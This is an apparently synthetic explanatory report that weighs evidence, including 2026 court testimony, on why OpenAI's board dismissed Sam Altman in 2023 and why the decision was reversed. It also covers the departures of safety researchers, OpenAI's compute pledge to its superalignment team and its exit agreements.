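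OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, showed that Sutskever had checked little of the rest. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. He had written that Y Combinator, the startup incubator Altman once ran, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. His only source was Murati, who was describing a conversation with Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He also had not spoken to several colleagues whose experiences he described. "It didn't occur to me," he said, because he had "fully believed" Murati. In the memo he had suggested that the directors talk to some of these people, but he did not know whether they had.

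Eddy asked whether relying on secondhand knowledge had been a mistake. Sutskever said such knowledge could be useful but was "an invitation for further investigation", and that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". This was a serious admission about the board's method, but he did not withdraw the memo, and he said he had since learned no facts that changed his view of one disputed incident.

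Sutskever and Murati both described Altman as deceptive, but Sutskever's testimony shows that he was often repeating what Murati had told him. Their accounts are not independent evidence on those points. The directors read Murati's evidence in Sutskever's memo, but they had direct knowledge of other matters, including the launch of ChatGPT and the dispute over Toner's seat.

Sutskever's financial interests make him more credible, if anything, because he had little to gain from confirming under oath that he had called OpenAI's chief executive a liar. He estimated his stake in the company at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees.

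### The testimony of 2026

In May 2026, the jury in Musk's lawsuit heard from most of the people involved in the dismissal. Toner testified by video that the process began when Sutskever confided some of his concerns to her. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes her as saying there was "no one single cause". The directors had discussed "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to their oversight.

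McCauley, also on video, described "buckets of concerns", including lies, resistance to oversight, complaints from senior staff and "repeated crisis events". "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, according to Piedmont Exedra. She thought other people at OpenAI had begun to copy Altman's dishonesty, and she called the result a "toxic culture of lying" (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*). *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026) also reports that Altman had misled a director about whether McCauley wanted Toner removed, and that the deployment of GPT-4 in India had been one of the board's red flags.

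According to Piedmont Exedra (2026), Sutskever testified to the jury in person about the memo he had prepared for the board. He confirmed its central accusation and called the situation a "Hail Mary", meaning a desperate last attempt.

Harrison Dupré reports that Murati agreed under oath that Altman had undermined her and set other executives against one another. But she had wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the board for a fuller justification. So although Murati supplied most of Sutskever's evidence, she did not share his conclusion. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, thought Murati's own records mostly made her story more confusing. Toner's view, relayed in 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), was that Murati had been waiting to see what would happen without realizing that she was the one deciding it.

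Altman rejected the testimony that he was dishonest. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he told the court. When Molo said that people Altman had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman replied, "I have heard people say that," according to Bloomberg Government. These general answers did not settle what had happened in any particular incident.

The sources had different reasons to slant their accounts. Toner and McCauley were defending their own decision, and Murati runs a competing company. Sutskever stood to lose money if he damaged OpenAI. WilmerHale worked for a board that had kept Altman. They still agree that the directors had stopped trusting him, which makes the official explanation one of the better-supported claims about the affair. They agree much less about how justified that distrust was.

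### Whether safety was a reason

The evidence about safety is the hardest to reconcile. WilmerHale found that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". But Toner said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes, so the directors could not tell how well those processes worked.

The two statements are compatible if "product safety" means the danger posed by a particular product. A board can dismiss a chief executive for dishonesty because he gave it false reports about safety, even if it has no reason to think that any product is dangerous. No former OpenAI director has said that the board dismissed Altman because it thought one of the company's models was too dangerous. Shear, whom the board appointed as interim chief executive two days after the dismissal, denied that a specific disagreement over safety had caused it.

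By Murati's account, Altman wrongly said that OpenAI's lawyers had excused GPT-4 Turbo, a model the company announced at DevDay, from review by its deployment safety board. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reports that Murati checked with Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive and lawyer, found that his account differed from Altman's, and sent the model through the safety board anyway.

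Molo argued to the jury that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Musk's expert on nonprofit governance, David Schizer, said no board could accept such conduct, even if the model later proved safe. But Schizer was assuming that Molo's claims were true, and Murati's account that she sent the model for review contradicts the first of them.

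Murati's account fits WilmerHale's finding well. She worried that she could not rely on what Altman told her, and her wider complaint about his contradictory statements was also about trust. She solved the immediate safety problem herself, and she would hardly have wanted him to stay in charge if she had thought he was about to release a dangerous system.

But the incident also shows that safety was part of the case against Altman. Sutskever's memo had a section on it, under a heading about Altman lying to Murati over Kwon's opinion. The directors had read this accusation about a safety review before they voted, so Toner can't have added the subject afterwards to make the dismissal look more principled.

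The section is weaker as proof of what Altman did. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon, and he did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board or whether Altman had opposed a review. He had believed Murati, so his memo and her testimony count as one source on this point. Only Altman and Kwon know firsthand what Kwon told Altman, and an honest misunderstanding of legal advice could also explain the conflicting accounts.

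The incident also does not directly confirm Toner's claim that Altman had misinformed the board, because Murati's complaint was that he had misinformed her. Toner's claim rests mostly on what she and McCauley have said, with the deployment in India as one reported example. The processes in question were also rather informal. In her deposition, Toner described the safety board's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time, as Lopatto (2026) reported from the courtroom.

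The two accounts conflict only if WilmerHale meant that safety had nothing to do with the loss of trust. Taylor and Summers interpreted its findings this broadly in The Economist, writing that the review had rejected the idea that "any kind of" AI safety concern had made it necessary to replace Altman. OpenAI's narrower summary covers product safety and the reasons for the decision, but does not address whether Altman misinformed the directors about safety procedures.

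McCauley's testimony counts against the wider reading. She said the board increasingly doubted that it was meaningfully overseeing the business at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". For her, candour mattered more because of what OpenAI was building. A board can hold that view without thinking any existing product is unsafe. The directors probably dismissed Altman because they did not trust him, and this distrust probably mattered more to some of them because they depended on him for information about safety.

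### Q*, commerce and effective altruism

The evidence against the Q* explanation is strong. Toner denied that a technical advance had frightened the directors, and WilmerHale ruled out the pace of development as a cause. Musk had speculated that a discovery frightened Sutskever, but Sutskever testified that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, so a discovery in the autumn of 2023 could not have caused his concerns, which began in 2022. OpenAI may well have had such a project, and some employees may have worried about it, but nobody has shown that it influenced the vote.

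More evidence supported the commercial explanation. According to reports from the week of the crisis, Sutskever and his allies objected to Altman's search for billions of dollars to develop AI chips and devices because they thought he was exploiting OpenAI's name. The launch of ChatGPT also had commercial consequences, but Toner and Zilis complained that Altman had not told the board about it, and a director could make that complaint while welcoming the product.

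The board's choice of Shear as the next chief executive is also evidence against the view that it dismissed Altman for commercializing too quickly. Shear said he was interested in commercializing OpenAI's technology with the board's support. If the directors had just removed Altman for moving too fast towards the market, they would have been unlikely to appoint a successor on those terms. Toner and McCauley argued in the Economist that self-governance could not reliably withstand "the pressure of profit incentives", but they drew that lesson from the whole affair, including Altman's return, so it does not show why they voted to remove him.

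Proving that effective altruists staged a coup would require showing that they planned the dismissal or controlled the vote. Toner and McCauley had only two of the four votes needed, and Fan and Nguyen do not list Sutskever or D'Angelo among the effective altruists on the board. Sutskever began the process by confiding in Toner, D'Angelo probably asked for the screenshots, and Murati supplied most of them. Sutskever said that he had not talked to Toner or McCauley very often in 2023.

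OpenAI's lawyer tried to connect the board with Anthropic through Toner's links to Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei of Anthropic, also had links to Open Philanthropy. Sutskever gave stronger evidence when he testified that, on the weekend after the dismissal, the directors had discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. He did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had approached the other first. He remembered Toner as the most supportive director and did not recall any of the others opposing the merger.

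Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea of a merger with Anthropic, and the talks ended almost at once over practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. If the dismissal had been a plan to hand OpenAI to Anthropic, Sutskever, who set it in motion, would presumably have known about the plan and supported it. A merger was also fairly natural to consider once OpenAI was in danger, since its charter had promised to help a safety-conscious rival under some conditions. The talks do make it more plausible that Toner preferred Anthropic's approach. It is unclear how much effective altruism influenced her vote or McCauley's.

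### Why the board acted in November

Sutskever explained the timing in his deposition. He said removing Altman "was not feasible" until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after a series of directors left.

Three departures in 2023 made it possible for four directors to dismiss Altman. The board began the year with nine members, so a majority was five. Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd then left for different reasons, which reduced the board to six and the majority to four. Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley provided those four votes.

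The departures made it possible to dismiss Altman, and the quarrel over Toner's paper probably gave the directors a reason to act quickly. Toner says Altman began lying to other directors after the paper appeared, to push her out. By her account, the board was "already talking pretty seriously" about dismissing him, and the lying further damaged its trust in him. If he had replaced her with an ally, his critics would have had only three of six votes, too few to remove him.

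The details of the quarrel are less clear than Toner's summary suggests. The Wall Street Journal's sources said, more mildly, that Altman had left one director with a misleading impression of another's view. Sutskever thought the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish. He had discussed Toner's future with Altman and had at least once supported her removal. Some of the opposition to her was therefore real, even if Altman misrepresented McCauley's position. Sutskever's testimony also makes personal revenge unlikely as the sole motive for the dismissal, because he had sided with Altman against Toner before voting with her to dismiss him.

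The same fear of being outmanoeuvred may explain why the directors prepared in secret and did not question more witnesses. Sutskever, however, told Eddy that the process "was rushed" because the board was "inexperienced".

### Explanations and verdicts

| Explanation | When it appeared | Main evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's lack of candour cost him the board's trust | November 17, 2023 | WilmerHale accepted that the board had stated its real reasons. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever confirmed them under oath. Altman denies being dishonest. | *Supported* as the reason for the decision |
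| Executives complained about his management | December 2023 | Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo before the vote, and Murati confirmed her concerns under oath. Much of the memo was secondhand. | *Supported* as a reason |
| Altman misinformed the board about safety processes | May 2024 | Toner's account, McCauley's testimony and the GPT-4 Turbo section of the memo. Murati said he misinformed her, which is a different claim. | *Partly supported* as a reason |
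| The directors thought a product was unsafe | November 2023 | WilmerHale and Shear rejected this, and no former director has claimed it. | *Contradicted* |
| Retaliation in the quarrel over Toner's paper | November 2023 | Toner said the quarrel damaged trust further. Sutskever had supported her removal and had doubted Altman for at least a year. | *Partly supported* for the timing, *contradicted* as the main reason |
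| The pace of commercialization | November 2023 | Anonymous reports supported it. WilmerHale ruled out the pace of development, and the board chose a successor who favoured commercialization. | *Contradicted* as the main reason |
| Alarm over Q* | November 22, 2023 | Toner denied it, and Sutskever's concerns were about a year old. | *Contradicted* |
| A coup by effective altruists | November 2023 | Two directors had links to the movement, but Sutskever began the process and the dismissal needed four votes. | *Contradicted* as a plot, *unresolved* as an influence on two votes |
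| Three directors had left the board | 2025, confirmed under oath that October | Sutskever said he had waited for this, and the four votes would not have been enough on the earlier board. | *Supported* for the timing |

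## Why the dismissal was reversed within five days

The four directors who dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, had agreed to take him back by the night of November 21. Their distrust of him explains the dismissal but not its reversal. Toner was still accusing him of lying long afterwards, and Sutskever, the only one of the four who publicly changed sides, did so because he feared for the company.

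Participants and commentators have offered six explanations for the reversal: employees were loyal to Altman; they wanted the money from a share sale that his dismissal had put at risk; Microsoft offered to hire them all; the board would not give its reasons; the board was too inexperienced to manage the dismissal; and the board lost the support of Murati and Sutskever. All six could be true, so the question is how much each contributed.

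The best evidence is a set of private messages between Altman, Murati and Microsoft's executives, which became public in 2026 through Musk's lawsuit. Musk's lawyers chose many of them to show Microsoft's influence over OpenAI. The directors' account comes mostly from their later testimony.

### Friday to Sunday

Field reports that on Thursday, November 16, the four directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. They told Murati that night. On Friday she phoned Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman at noon that he was fired. Scott wrote that she "sounded like she had been run over by a truck", according to GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from the lawsuit.

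The directors also removed Brockman from the board. He quit OpenAI that night, and so did Pachocki and a few other researchers. Scott told colleagues that a "whole horde" of employees had promised Altman and Brockman they would resign too. Altman flew home to San Francisco and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" with lawyers, investors and a crisis-communications adviser.

At 7:42 on Saturday morning, Nadella texted Altman that he had "one idea". By evening, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and were ready to file them when Washington State's offices opened on Monday.

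The board was already negotiating with Altman. According to news reports that weekend, the directors agreed in principle to resign and let him return, then missed the deadline for doing so. A private text that Altman sent Murati on Sunday night supports these reports, at least in part. In it, he asked why the board had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back".

The brief merger talks with Anthropic took place the same weekend. Sutskever recalled in his deposition that Toner told the other directors about the proposal on a call, and that a second call followed with Dario and Daniela Amodei. He remembered Anthropic's side as excited but worried about practical challenges, whereas press reports at the time said only that Dario Amodei had refused. Sutskever confirmed the talks to the jury, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

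Sutskever did not know what the practical obstacles to a merger with Anthropic were. Microsoft may have been one. An internal OpenAI memo from 2019, cited by GeekWire, gave Microsoft approval rights over any merger, and it was unlikely to approve one that put a competitor's leaders in charge. This is a guess, but the board had few other options, since Anthropic was one of the few organizations that could have supplied a whole leadership team at once.

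On Sunday Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's headquarters, where executives including Murati were pressing the board to reinstate them, Fortune (2023) reported in a story it was still updating. The board instead issued a second statement, calling its decision "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI". Murati texted Nadella that she was not putting her name on the statement.

Two executives from other technology companies reportedly turned down the chief executive job before Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, accepted it. Altman, waiting for news, asked Murati whether things were "directionally good or bad". She answered, "Sam this is very bad," and called his successor "rando twitch guy". Field dates this exchange to about 2:30 on Monday morning, but Shear already had the job on Sunday, so the timestamps are probably not in California time.

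### Monday and Tuesday

Late on Sunday night Nadella announced that Microsoft was prepared to hire Altman and key members of his team. On Monday nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to quit and join them at Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. Murati texted Scott that they were "close to having the board resign". When Scott asked, "For real this time?", she replied, "It seems so," and cited Sutskever's signature as evidence.

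By Tuesday the negotiations were mostly about who would replace the directors. Altman consulted Nadella, Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, by text. An unredacted version of the texts, published during the trial, shows that Scott gave a "strong strong no" to Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business. Nadella also objected to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. According to GeekWire, Nadella admitted in court that both objections concerned ties to Microsoft's competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who joined the board in March 2024.

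Altman then proposed a board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo. He would return as chief executive but not as a director, and Taylor would handle the investigation into the dismissal. Smith thought Summers was too risky a choice because he was "so mercurial". Altman called the arrangement "bullshit" but said he would accept it because he wanted to save the company. OpenAI announced the deal late that night, which is why some sources date Altman's return to November 21 and others to November 22. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their board seats.

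These texts support Musk's claim that Microsoft influenced the choice of a charity's directors, though it had no vote. Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored Nadella's suggestions. The board was legally free to ignore them, but the directors were bargaining with Altman over the survival of a company that ran on Microsoft's computers, so Nadella's objections would have been hard to ignore.

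In return for their seats, the outgoing directors kept Altman off the board for the time being, kept D'Angelo on it, and got Altman to agree to the inquiry that WilmerHale later carried out. They were less successful in getting an independent board. McCauley testified that Altman had already proposed Taylor as a director before the crisis, and that she doubted Taylor could make decisions without favoring Altman. She recalled that Taylor himself had mentioned his long acquaintance with Altman as a possible concern, according to Heath in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*.

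### The employees' letter

The employees wrote that the way the board had acted "has jeopardized all of this work and undermined our mission and company". They also objected that the board had replaced Murati within two days of appointing her.

Reports usually give 745 signatures out of 770 employees, or nearly 97 percent. Others give 738, and Field gives "more than 750". 凤凰网科技 gives more than 700 out of about 770. Some academic work gives 91 percent, which is also about 700 people. Employees kept signing after the letter became public, so the lower numbers are probably earlier counts. Some of the remaining difference may be rounding.

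Even the lowest count of signatures was enough to show that the board had lost the staff's support. It is much weaker evidence of their motives, because when almost everyone signs, the count doesn't separate enthusiastic signers from reluctant ones. Colleagues phoned and messaged some of those who hesitated, and signing did not commit anyone to leaving that day.

Altman knew about the letter before the board received it. During the night of texting, he asked Murati whether it was time to send it. She told him it "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and simply did not want his "hand on agi". He was therefore involved in at least the timing of the protest, though this doesn't mean the anger was manufactured.

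Loyalty to Altman is *partly supported* as a reason for the reversal. The best evidence is that Brockman, Pachocki and the others resigned on Friday, before Nadella had texted Altman his idea. For the hundreds who signed on Monday, loyalty to him is hard to separate from loyalty to colleagues, anger at the board and fear that the company would collapse.

### The pending share sale

Many employees also had a lot of money at stake. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was about to lead a tender offer, in which outside investors would buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Because OpenAI was a private company, employees had few other ways to sell them. Within hours of the dismissal, Thrive put the deal on hold and suggested that it would go ahead only if Altman returned. "We just immediately went to war," its founder, Josh Kushner, later recalled. The sale went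 ahead after Altman came back.

An employee who stayed under Shear could therefore expect to lose the payout, while one who followed Altman to Microsoft might lose little. Nadella confirmed in his deposition that Microsoft had estimated that absorbing OpenAI's team would cost roughly $25 billion, enough to match their pay and the stakes OpenAI had promised them. That averages about $32 million for each of 770 employees, although individual amounts varied enormously. Lightcap, the chief operating officer, texted Altman and Nadella that the bill would be $25 billion or $29 billion, depending on whether it included Sutskever's vested shares. Heath infers that Sutskever held about $4 billion.

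It is unclear how much of this ordinary employees knew on Monday. The incentive is well documented, but nobody has published messages in which employees gave money as their reason for signing. Sutskever, who had more to lose than almost anyone, testified that he was not worried about his equity that weekend. The share sale is *partly supported* as an explanation. It made backing Altman the financially safer choice, which would have mattered even to people who also had better reasons.

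### Microsoft's offer

Nadella said in his deposition, reported by GeekWire, that he wanted to hire OpenAI's staff because his greatest fear was losing them all to Microsoft's competitors. He told the jury that he wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from founding a new company or going to Google or Musk's xAI, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. He also said that hiring them was "definitely not my preferred thing". He would rather have had Altman back at OpenAI, and the job offer made that more likely.

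Microsoft's offer gave the hundreds of employees threatening to leave OpenAI somewhere to go together. Microsoft also owned the computers on which OpenAI trained its models and, according to a filing by Musk's lawyers that Heath quotes, had rights to all the technology OpenAI had developed except AGI. So if the board had held out, they might have continued the same work inside an ordinary company, with no charity in control of it.

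Microsoft's offer is *supported* as the reason the employees' threat was so powerful. It doesn't explain why they were angry, since the resignations began before Microsoft made it. Whether Microsoft would really have hired more than 700 people and paid $25 billion for them is *unresolved*, because it had done the legal work but never had to keep its promise.

### Silence and inexperience

The board followed legal advice in its brief Friday statement, and the directors then refused to add to it. Nadella testified that they never gave him a specific explanation. Reid Hoffman, a former OpenAI director who was on Microsoft's board, phoned around for evidence of embezzlement or sexual harassment and found none. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's reporting, Murati and other executives told the directors at one meeting that they would quit unless the directors explained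 themselves or resigned within 30 minutes.

The directors may have kept quiet partly to protect Murati, who had supplied most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #12*, draws this conclusion from Hagey's article. Publishing the evidence without exposing her would have been difficult, and the directors were relying on her to run the company.

He adds that the board did not tell even Murati why it had dismissed Altman. That may have been true on Friday, but on Sunday night she texted Altman, "They've walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you". She continued to support his return. Her reaction gives reason to doubt that a fuller explanation would have prevented the reversal, though explaining the decision to the whole staff on Friday might have worked better than explaining it privately two days later.

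The board's refusal to give reasons is *partly supported* as an explanation for the reversal. Because of it, Microsoft and the executives did not give the board the benefit of the doubt, and Altman's advisers could tell their version of events unopposed. But the one important person who did hear the reasons was not persuaded.

Nadella called the directors' handling of the dismissal "amateur city", but he had a grievance of his own because he thought they should have called him first. Sutskever's criticism carries more weight because he was one of the directors. He said that the process was rushed and the board inexperienced, and he told the jury that the board had accepted "legal advice that wasn't very good", according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

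The directors' actions that weekend support his account. They had no permanent successor ready, gave their interim chief executive less than a day's notice, and apparently did not make sure that she would defend the decision. Reuters reports that Sutskever avoided the internet for most of the weekend and did not at first know about Microsoft's plan. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) covers Toner's complaint that a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her, which suggests that the directors were also under legal pressure from within OpenAI.

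The evidence *supports* inexperience as the reason the board was so badly prepared, but only *partly supports* it as the reason the dismissal failed. More experienced directors would probably have called Microsoft and secured a successor, but they would have faced the same share sale and dependence on Microsoft.

### Losing Murati and Sutskever

The directors had some reason to expect Murati's support. She had given them much of their evidence, and Sutskever testified that he had discussed removing Altman with her "for a long time". But Murati described her complaints more narrowly, as "completely management related". She said she had been asking Altman to lead clearly and not undermine her, which she could have done without wanting him dismissed.

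Toner testified that Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Toner thought Murati could have done that herself by telling the staff that her conversations with the directors had influenced the board. She found Murati "strikingly unsupportive" and "totally uninterested" in doing so. Toner was explaining her own defeat, but the texts confirm her main point. Murati told Altman on Sunday that she hoped Nadella could "help undo this", and she was the first to sign the employees' letter.

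Murati gave her fullest explanation at a Bloomberg conference in June 2026. According to 凤凰网科技, she said she had realized that the decision could be catastrophic for the company and that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly. A text she sent Nadella that Monday supports her account of her motive. In it she asked for a public statement of support for the team, saying it was very important that "we don't lose researchers to Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Musk.

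Mira Murati's claim that OpenAI would have collapsed is harder to assess, because she helped make a collapse likely. As interim chief executive she worked to bring Altman back, and she then put her name at the top of a letter threatening to leave, so the danger of mass resignations was not outside her control. She may also have been under pressure. An unnamed person has said that Altman told her his allies were looking for damaging information about her. Altman says he does not recall the conversation.

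Sutskever changed sides for much the same reason. He said under oath that he had withdrawn his support for the dismissal because he "thought that OpenAI would be destroyed". Ortutay and O'Brien report that he gave the jury the same reason for signing the letter. He did not take back his criticism of Altman, so he apparently still thought the dismissal was justified but no longer thought it was worth the risk to OpenAI.

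The evidence supports the explanation that the board reversed the dismissal partly because it lost Murati and Sutskever as allies. Murati's opposition left the board without a leader the staff would follow. Sutskever's signature on the employees' letter showed the staff and Microsoft that the directors were divided.

### What the board would have needed to prevail

The board never lost its legal power. Under the 2016 bylaws, a majority could remove any director by written consent, without a meeting or prior notice. Vinod Khosla, an investor in OpenAI, asked that Monday whether the meeting had been "even legal" (Fortune, 2023), but the four directors who removed Altman and Brockman were a majority of six and did not need a meeting. Only those four remained on the board, and D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley had three of the four votes even without Sutskever's support. No investor or employee could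 remove them, and Altman could return only if they agreed.

The directors had legal control over OpenAI's offices and contracts and could choose its chief executive, but they could not make anyone work for that person. Thrive could decline to buy shares, and Microsoft could hire whoever resigned. For the dismissal to last, the directors needed enough employees and investors to cooperate with a new chief executive, or they had to be willing to let the company fail.

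Sutskever recalled a meeting at which executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. He remembered Toner replying, in even more direct words, that it would be consistent with the mission. Her reply was defensible as a statement of a charity director's duty, which was to the mission and not to the company. Sutskever said he could imagine agreeing with her in extreme circumstances, but that in November 2023 his answer was "definitely 'No'". Microsoft's offer also weakened Toner's argument, because if OpenAI had been destroyed, its work might only have moved to Microsoft.

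Whether the directors could have won the cooperation they needed is conjecture, but the most plausible guess is that the outcome depended on Murati. If she had told the staff on Friday that she shared the board's concerns and would lead the company, the board would have had a familiar chief executive and a witness to support its statement. Brockman and Pachocki would probably have left anyway, and nobody knows how many others would have followed them.

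Talking to Microsoft in advance might also have helped the board. Nadella wanted continuity above all and might have accepted a successor who could keep the researchers. But he was close to Altman, and a warning to Microsoft could easily have reached Altman before the vote.

It is even harder to say what would have happened without the pending share sale. Employees would have had one less reason to want Altman back, but some had resigned on Friday without waiting to see whether they would be paid. thezvi thinks OpenAI could easily have continued under someone else if Altman had not threatened to destroy it. But on Sunday night Altman texted Murati that he was "still willing to just walk away if that helps", although by then Microsoft had a subsidiary ready for him.

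The directors feared that Altman would use any delay to force Toner off the board, so they acted without taking the time to check Sutskever's evidence or find a successor. Acting quickly helped them win the vote on Thursday, but it left them unprepared for what happened on Friday.

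## Safety researchers who left OpenAI in 2024 or were dismissed in 2026

Sutskever helped dismiss Altman, then signed the letter that helped bring him back. He left OpenAI six months later, and the company announced his exit on May 14, 2024. Altman called Sutskever "easily one of the greatest minds of our generation". Sutskever wrote on X that he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial" under Altman, Brockman and their colleagues.

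His farewell is hard to reconcile with the memo in which he had accused Altman of lying. He may have regained some confidence in OpenAI, or he may just have been polite. He also had a large stake in the company, and under its exit terms at the time, former employees who criticized it could lose their equity. It is unclear whether he signed those terms.

Jan Leike was much blunter. He and Sutskever had led OpenAI's superalignment team, set up in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems far more intelligent than themselves. Leike resigned in the same week as Sutskever and explained why on X on May 17. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time, and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes struggling for computing power. He also said that safety culture had lost out to "shiny products", a line that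 Fortune (2024) and many others quoted.

Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had "a lot more to do". The next day Brockman posted a longer reply that he and Altman had signed. They thanked Leike, listed what OpenAI had done to prepare for safe deployment, and wrote that there was "no proven playbook" for reaching AGI. They did not address Leike's complaint about computing power.

Leike joined Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, later that month, which gave him a stake in how his departure was explained. But Altman had already conceded part of Leike's criticism by then, and nobody has suggested another reason for the resignation. The explanation that Leike left because he disagreed with OpenAI's leaders is *supported*.

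His broader claim, that safety had lost priority across the company, is only *partly supported*. Fortune (2024) reported that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by August 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had resigned in April, told the magazine of a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks of AGI. He suspected that many of his former colleagues shared his view that OpenAI was unready for AGI, but he could not speak for all of them. But John Schulman, a co-founder who left for Anthropic that August to concentrate on alignment research, wrote that he was not leaving because of a lack of support for such research, and that OpenAI's leaders had been committed to investing in it.

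OpenAI closed the superalignment team within days of Leike's resignation and gave his responsibilities to Schulman. It later closed two more teams that did related work. The Next Web reports that the AGI Readiness team closed in October 2024, when its leader Miles Brundage resigned, and that the Mission Alignment team closed in February 2026 after 16 months. These closures are weak evidence about OpenAI's priorities, because a company can move safety researchers into its main research groups to give them either more influence or less.

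### The computing pledge

When OpenAI announced the superalignment team, it promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years to aligning superintelligence. Leike's complaint the following May raised the question of whether OpenAI had kept the promise.

Four days later Fortune's Jeremy Kahn reported that OpenAI had not kept its 20 percent commitment. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told him that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for computing power, although the team had never come close to using that share. TechCrunch had already published a similar account from one unnamed source. That source may also have spoken to Fortune, but Leike had made the central complaint under his own name.

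In a letter to five US senators in July 2024, OpenAI wrote that it had promised the computing power to AI safety in general and had always meant the pledge to cover work across the company. The original announcement partly supports this, since OpenAI wrote there that it expected many teams to contribute. But the announcement was specifically about aligning superintelligence. "AI safety" could also include routine work on ChatGPT, such as stopping it from giving dangerous instructions, so the later wording made the promise much easier to keep.

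The schedule was just as vague. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023, so that the pledge covered 20,000. If researchers were supposed to have all 20,000 from the start, OpenAI had broken its promise by the time Leike left in May 2024. If they only had to have 20,000 by 2027, a few hundred chips at that point might have been consistent with the pledge. And because the pledge counted only what OpenAI had "secured to date", 20,000 chips could have become a small share of the company's total as it bought more.

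The claim that the superalignment team received far less than 20 percent is *partly supported* by Leike's statement and anonymous sources. Whether OpenAI broke the pledge is *unresolved*. Settling it would require the internal allocation records and any schedule the leaders had agreed with the team.

### The exit agreements

On the day Leike published his criticism, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox why so few former employees had done the same. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement that also forbade them to reveal that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo had refused to sign. He told The New York Times that his equity was worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned, and that he had been prepared to lose all of it.

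Altman responded on X the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that the provision should not have been in any document. "i did not know this was happening and i should have," he added. He said the company had already spent about a month correcting its standard paperwork.

Piper then obtained the documents and published a second article on May 22. A termination letter gave one employee 60 days to sign a release to keep vested equity. In practice some people had only seven days, and when one of them asked for more time to find a lawyer, OpenAI warned that not signing could affect their equity. The founding papers of the company that managed employees' shares also had several passages that let OpenAI cancel vested equity or stop its owner from selling it. Altman had signed those papers on April 10, 2023.

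Altman's signature shows that he approved papers containing the power to cancel equity, but he may not have read those passages, because chief executives sign many long documents drafted by lawyers. He may also have meant that he did not know how staff were using the provision against departing employees. Whether he knew is unresolved, though emails between him and the lawyers who designed the terms, or testimony from the staff who handled departures, could settle it. Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, accepted blame for how long the company had taken to notice the problem.

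On May 23, 2024, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement promising not to criticize the company. It also released those who had signed from that promise, except where OpenAI had made the same promise to them.

OpenAI's power to block share sales took longer to resolve. OpenAI could have punished critics by excluding them from the next tender offer, even without cancelling their equity. When the senators asked about this in July, OpenAI repeated only that it had never cancelled vested equity. However, CNBC had reported in June that OpenAI would let current and former employees sell on the same terms.

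### How the agreements distort the record

Suppose 100 people leave a company and 40 have serious criticisms, which perhaps 20 would normally make public. If speaking could cost them most of their wealth, only two might do so, and a reader could easily assume the other 98 were satisfied. The two who speak would also be unusual, perhaps because they are the angriest, have the least equity to lose, or have a competitor to promote.

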